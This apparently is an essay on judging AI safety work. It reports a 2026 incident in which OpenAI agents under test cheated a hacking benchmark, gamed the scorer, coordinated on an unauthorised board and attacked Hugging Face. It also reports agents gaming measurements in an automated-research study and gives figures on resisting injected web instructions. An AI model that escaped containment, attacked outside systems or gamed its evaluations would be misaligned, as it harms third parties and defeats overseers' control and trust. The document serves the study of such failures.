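The breach began while OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks by themselves, on a benchmark of hacking problems. The agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them from reaching outside systems. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole benchmark. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept the results.

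About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of them directly attacked Hugging Face. People had previously thought that only one or two agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The breach is strong evidence for part of the hazard, because it shows that large numbers of agents can work together against their developer's instructions and attack an outside company. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside testing environments. Any company that claims credit for containing its agents now needs better evidence than the absence of reported escapes.

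The breach is harder to fit into the argument over catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor expected badly behaved systems to fail first in less important settings, and this one failed during a test and its developer then deactivated it. But the test was supposed to be a safe place to fail, and the agents still attacked another company.

The agents were trying to get a good score, which does not show that they would have pursued power or harmed people on a large scale. The benchmark may also have made cheating more likely, because agents are known to cheat when given impossible tasks. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* cites the report's estimate that 30 to 40% of the benchmark's target programs could not be broken into in the intended way. But companies also give their agents impossible tasks by accident, so it would be wrong to dismiss the breach as a product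 of a bad test.

The nuclear regulator could calculate the probability of core damage from a reactor fault such as the hole at Davis-Besse because it had a model of the remaining protections. Nobody has a comparable model for AI agents. Suppose that three more protections would have had to fail before a breach like this one became a catastrophe. If they fail independently, the probability of catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 if each had a 10% chance of failing, and 1 in 8 if each had a 50% chance. The known facts about the breach do not show which figure is closer, or even whether three is the right number.

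In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view that the breach was a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get. The experiments on near misses suggest that describing the breach as a disaster that almost happened may encourage people to take precautions, but people can't learn from that description how close the disaster was.

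The investigation had serious limits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two from the AI testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, although trouble had started earlier and continued later. They could not tell from that week alone whether such behaviour was common.

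There was also far too much material for three people to read. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* point out that the investigators relied on OpenAI's own models to analyse it, including one that had played a small part in the incident. In one case, the analysis failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. OpenAI could also remove material from the report before publication. Some commenters therefore refuse to call the investigation independent. That seems too harsh a judgment of the findings, since Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI made no undisclosed redactions that mattered to their conclusions, and the company invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. But it is a fair criticism of letting a company decide what its investigators may study.

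### Measuring an improvement

Researchers can test some safety work by comparing a model before and after a change. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known problems, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and following harmful instructions hidden in documents.

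The agents worked on one problem at a time. Each proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about half an hour, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score each method closed:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results before taking a root. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks but none on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is zero. This stops an agent from earning a good score by improving only on the easiest benchmark.

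Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark for each problem hidden from the agents. The leading methods beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

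This is better evidence than a company's statement that its models have become safer, because the comparison isolates the effect of the training. The agents' apparent advantage over human researchers is less convincing. Their best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, but the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best score was also the highest of roughly 150 attempts, so part of it was luck.

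Chen and colleagues also found the agents gaming the measurements in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the researchers warn that agents that tried harder to avoid detection might do more damage.

Training that improves a benchmark score may not reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose training cuts the share of test questions on which a model deceives people from 10% to 5%. The risk may not change if a catastrophe would come from a rare kind of deception that the test does not include. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they describe their benchmarks as only proxies for behaviour in real use.

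Assigning credit is harder when nobody can easily check the work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry that automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A company might then release a dangerous model, confident that it was safe. The research would have raised the risk of catastrophe, and the formula for a non-event would no longer apply.

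### What different kinds of work can show

An evaluator can demand more direct evidence for some kinds of safety work than for others.

| Kind of work | What an evaluator can compare | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | The same model with the safeguard on and off | Whether real attackers would find another way |
| Repaired vulnerabilities | The same attack before and after the repair | Whether anybody would have used the weakness |
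| Withheld releases | Test results, limited trials and similar released models | What users would have done, and whether a rival's model would have done the same harm |
| Alignment research | Models trained with and without the method | Whether it works on more advanced models and rare failures |
| Policy and building up the field | Decisions or careers that changed, compared with similar cases | Whether those changes reduced the danger, and whether others would have made them anyway |

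The quality of the evidence varies even within one row. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ignore malicious instructions on web pages. In one set of tests it ignored 95% of them, compared with 82% and 89% for two versions of an earlier product. In another set, it avoided actions that would leak private information in only 67% of cases, compared with 75% for one of the earlier versions. These figures compare different models, so they can't isolate the effect of the new training. They also leave out the other protections around the model. Testing each protection alone and then all of them together would give better evidence.

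Repaired vulnerabilities most resemble the Year 2000 repairs. If an AI system finds a weakness in a hospital's software, engineers can show that an attack works before the repair and fails afterwards. The repair prevents that attack, but it deserves less credit if the hospital's supplier was about to find the weakness anyway.

Crediting policy and field-building work with reducing risk requires the longest chain of argument. Suppose a fellowship trains 20 people to work on AI safety, and 12 of them would have entered the field without it. The fellowship added eight people, but their research reduces risk only if it succeeds and a company uses it. A funder with more good applicants than places could choose among them by lottery, then compare the later careers of those accepted and those rejected. This would give solid evidence of how many people the fellowship adds to the field, but not of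 whether their research succeeds or gets used.

Work can have a large effect even when the evidence for that effect is weak. For example, a law that requires every company to test its models might matter more than a filter whose performance anyone can measure. The evaluator should give a wider range of estimates for the law's effect, but should not automatically rank the law below the filter.

### Consequences for funders

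Funders who pay only for measurable results will neglect early work. Chen and colleagues could measure progress on deception because other people had already identified the problem and built tests for it. A funder who had insisted on benchmark scores from the beginning would not have paid for the first tests. Such a funder would also not pay for work on dangers that nobody has yet described well enough to measure, which may include the worst ones.

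The agents' low cost strengthens this temptation. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. As measurable improvements become cheap, funders will be able to buy many of them, but may end up with excellent scores on ten known problems and little understanding of a new one.

Paying people for how worried they are has the opposite fault. A researcher who believes the danger is small may lose a grant to one who describes it more dramatically. Companies face pressure in both directions. Admitting to a danger may bring regulation, but a precautionary rating can earn a company praise before anybody has checked its safeguards. A critic wrote in *ChatGPT Agent* that if OpenAI claimed to meet its own "High" standard for security, outsiders would basically have no way to disprove it. It was reasonable for NTI to praise the rating as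 cautious, but funders and regulators should credit safeguards separately, and only after testing them.

Funders can pay for early work in advance, based on its expected value. As with the charity protecting the rare bird, they can also ask for smaller predictions that they can check within a year or two. For example, a researcher who thinks that a kind of deception will become more common in larger models can predict how much more common, and by when.

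Funders should also pay for tests that could come out either way. Hong and colleagues, for example, registered their main measure before their trial began and published a result less alarming than experts had forecast. The trial's funders, who included an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, advised on the design but had no authority over it. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest joint studies by researchers who disagree about AI risk, which would make it harder for either side to reject the test after seeing the result.

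Some projects are useful whether highly advanced AI is hard to control or AI turns out to be a normal technology. In the invented example below, a funder scores how much good three projects would do in each case.

| Project | AI is hard to control | AI is a normal technology | Average if the first view has a 10% chance | Average if it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require companies to report incidents | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
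| Research on controlling highly advanced AI | 10 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Allow only a few companies to build powerful models | 8 | −4 | −2.8 | 2 |

The restriction has a negative score in one column because Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such limits would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses. They would choose reporting, which needs no estimate of the probability. Reporting is a sensible minimum, but a funder who chose only such projects would never pay for the control research, even if they thought there was a 50% chance that people would badly need it. A funder in real doubt would do better to split the money between the first two projects.

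### What to record now

Outside evaluators can't yet calculate the probability that a particular AI company has prevented a catastrophe, but they can collect evidence that would otherwise disappear. A law requiring audits could make companies provide it.

| What to record | What it would help a later evaluator to judge |
|---|---|
| Results with each safeguard on and off, including failed tests | How much the safeguard reduced the measured danger |
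| Every incident, and how many agents were running at the time | Whether incidents became rarer or people only reported fewer |
| Which protections failed and which still worked | How close an incident came to causing greater harm |
| The test results that would stop a release, written down beforehand | Whether safety was the real reason for withholding a model |
| Dated predictions about models with weaker safeguards | Whether the company exaggerated the danger |

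The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies systematically log incidents in which AI agents misbehave and investigate the most serious ones in depth. METR wants to know what caused the misbehavior and how training contributed, and it would prefer that independent researchers conduct the investigations or at least review them. It has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. Without a common rule about what to report, however, a careful company will look more dangerous than a careless one because it will report more incidents.

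Auditors need enough access to test the company's account. An auditor who sees only the successful tests, or only a week chosen by the company, can confirm that the documents are accurate and still miss the main problem. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* proposes that after a serious enough incident, the law should give investigators the kind of access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have. This would also protect auditors who now depend on a company's goodwill to be invited back.

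Full access to a dangerous model creates risks, so companies may have good reasons to restrict it. They could keep a secure copy and let approved investigators run agreed experiments on it under supervision. If a company refuses, the auditor should record the refusal and the reason given, so that a later evaluator does not assume that the experiments were run and the results were reassuring.
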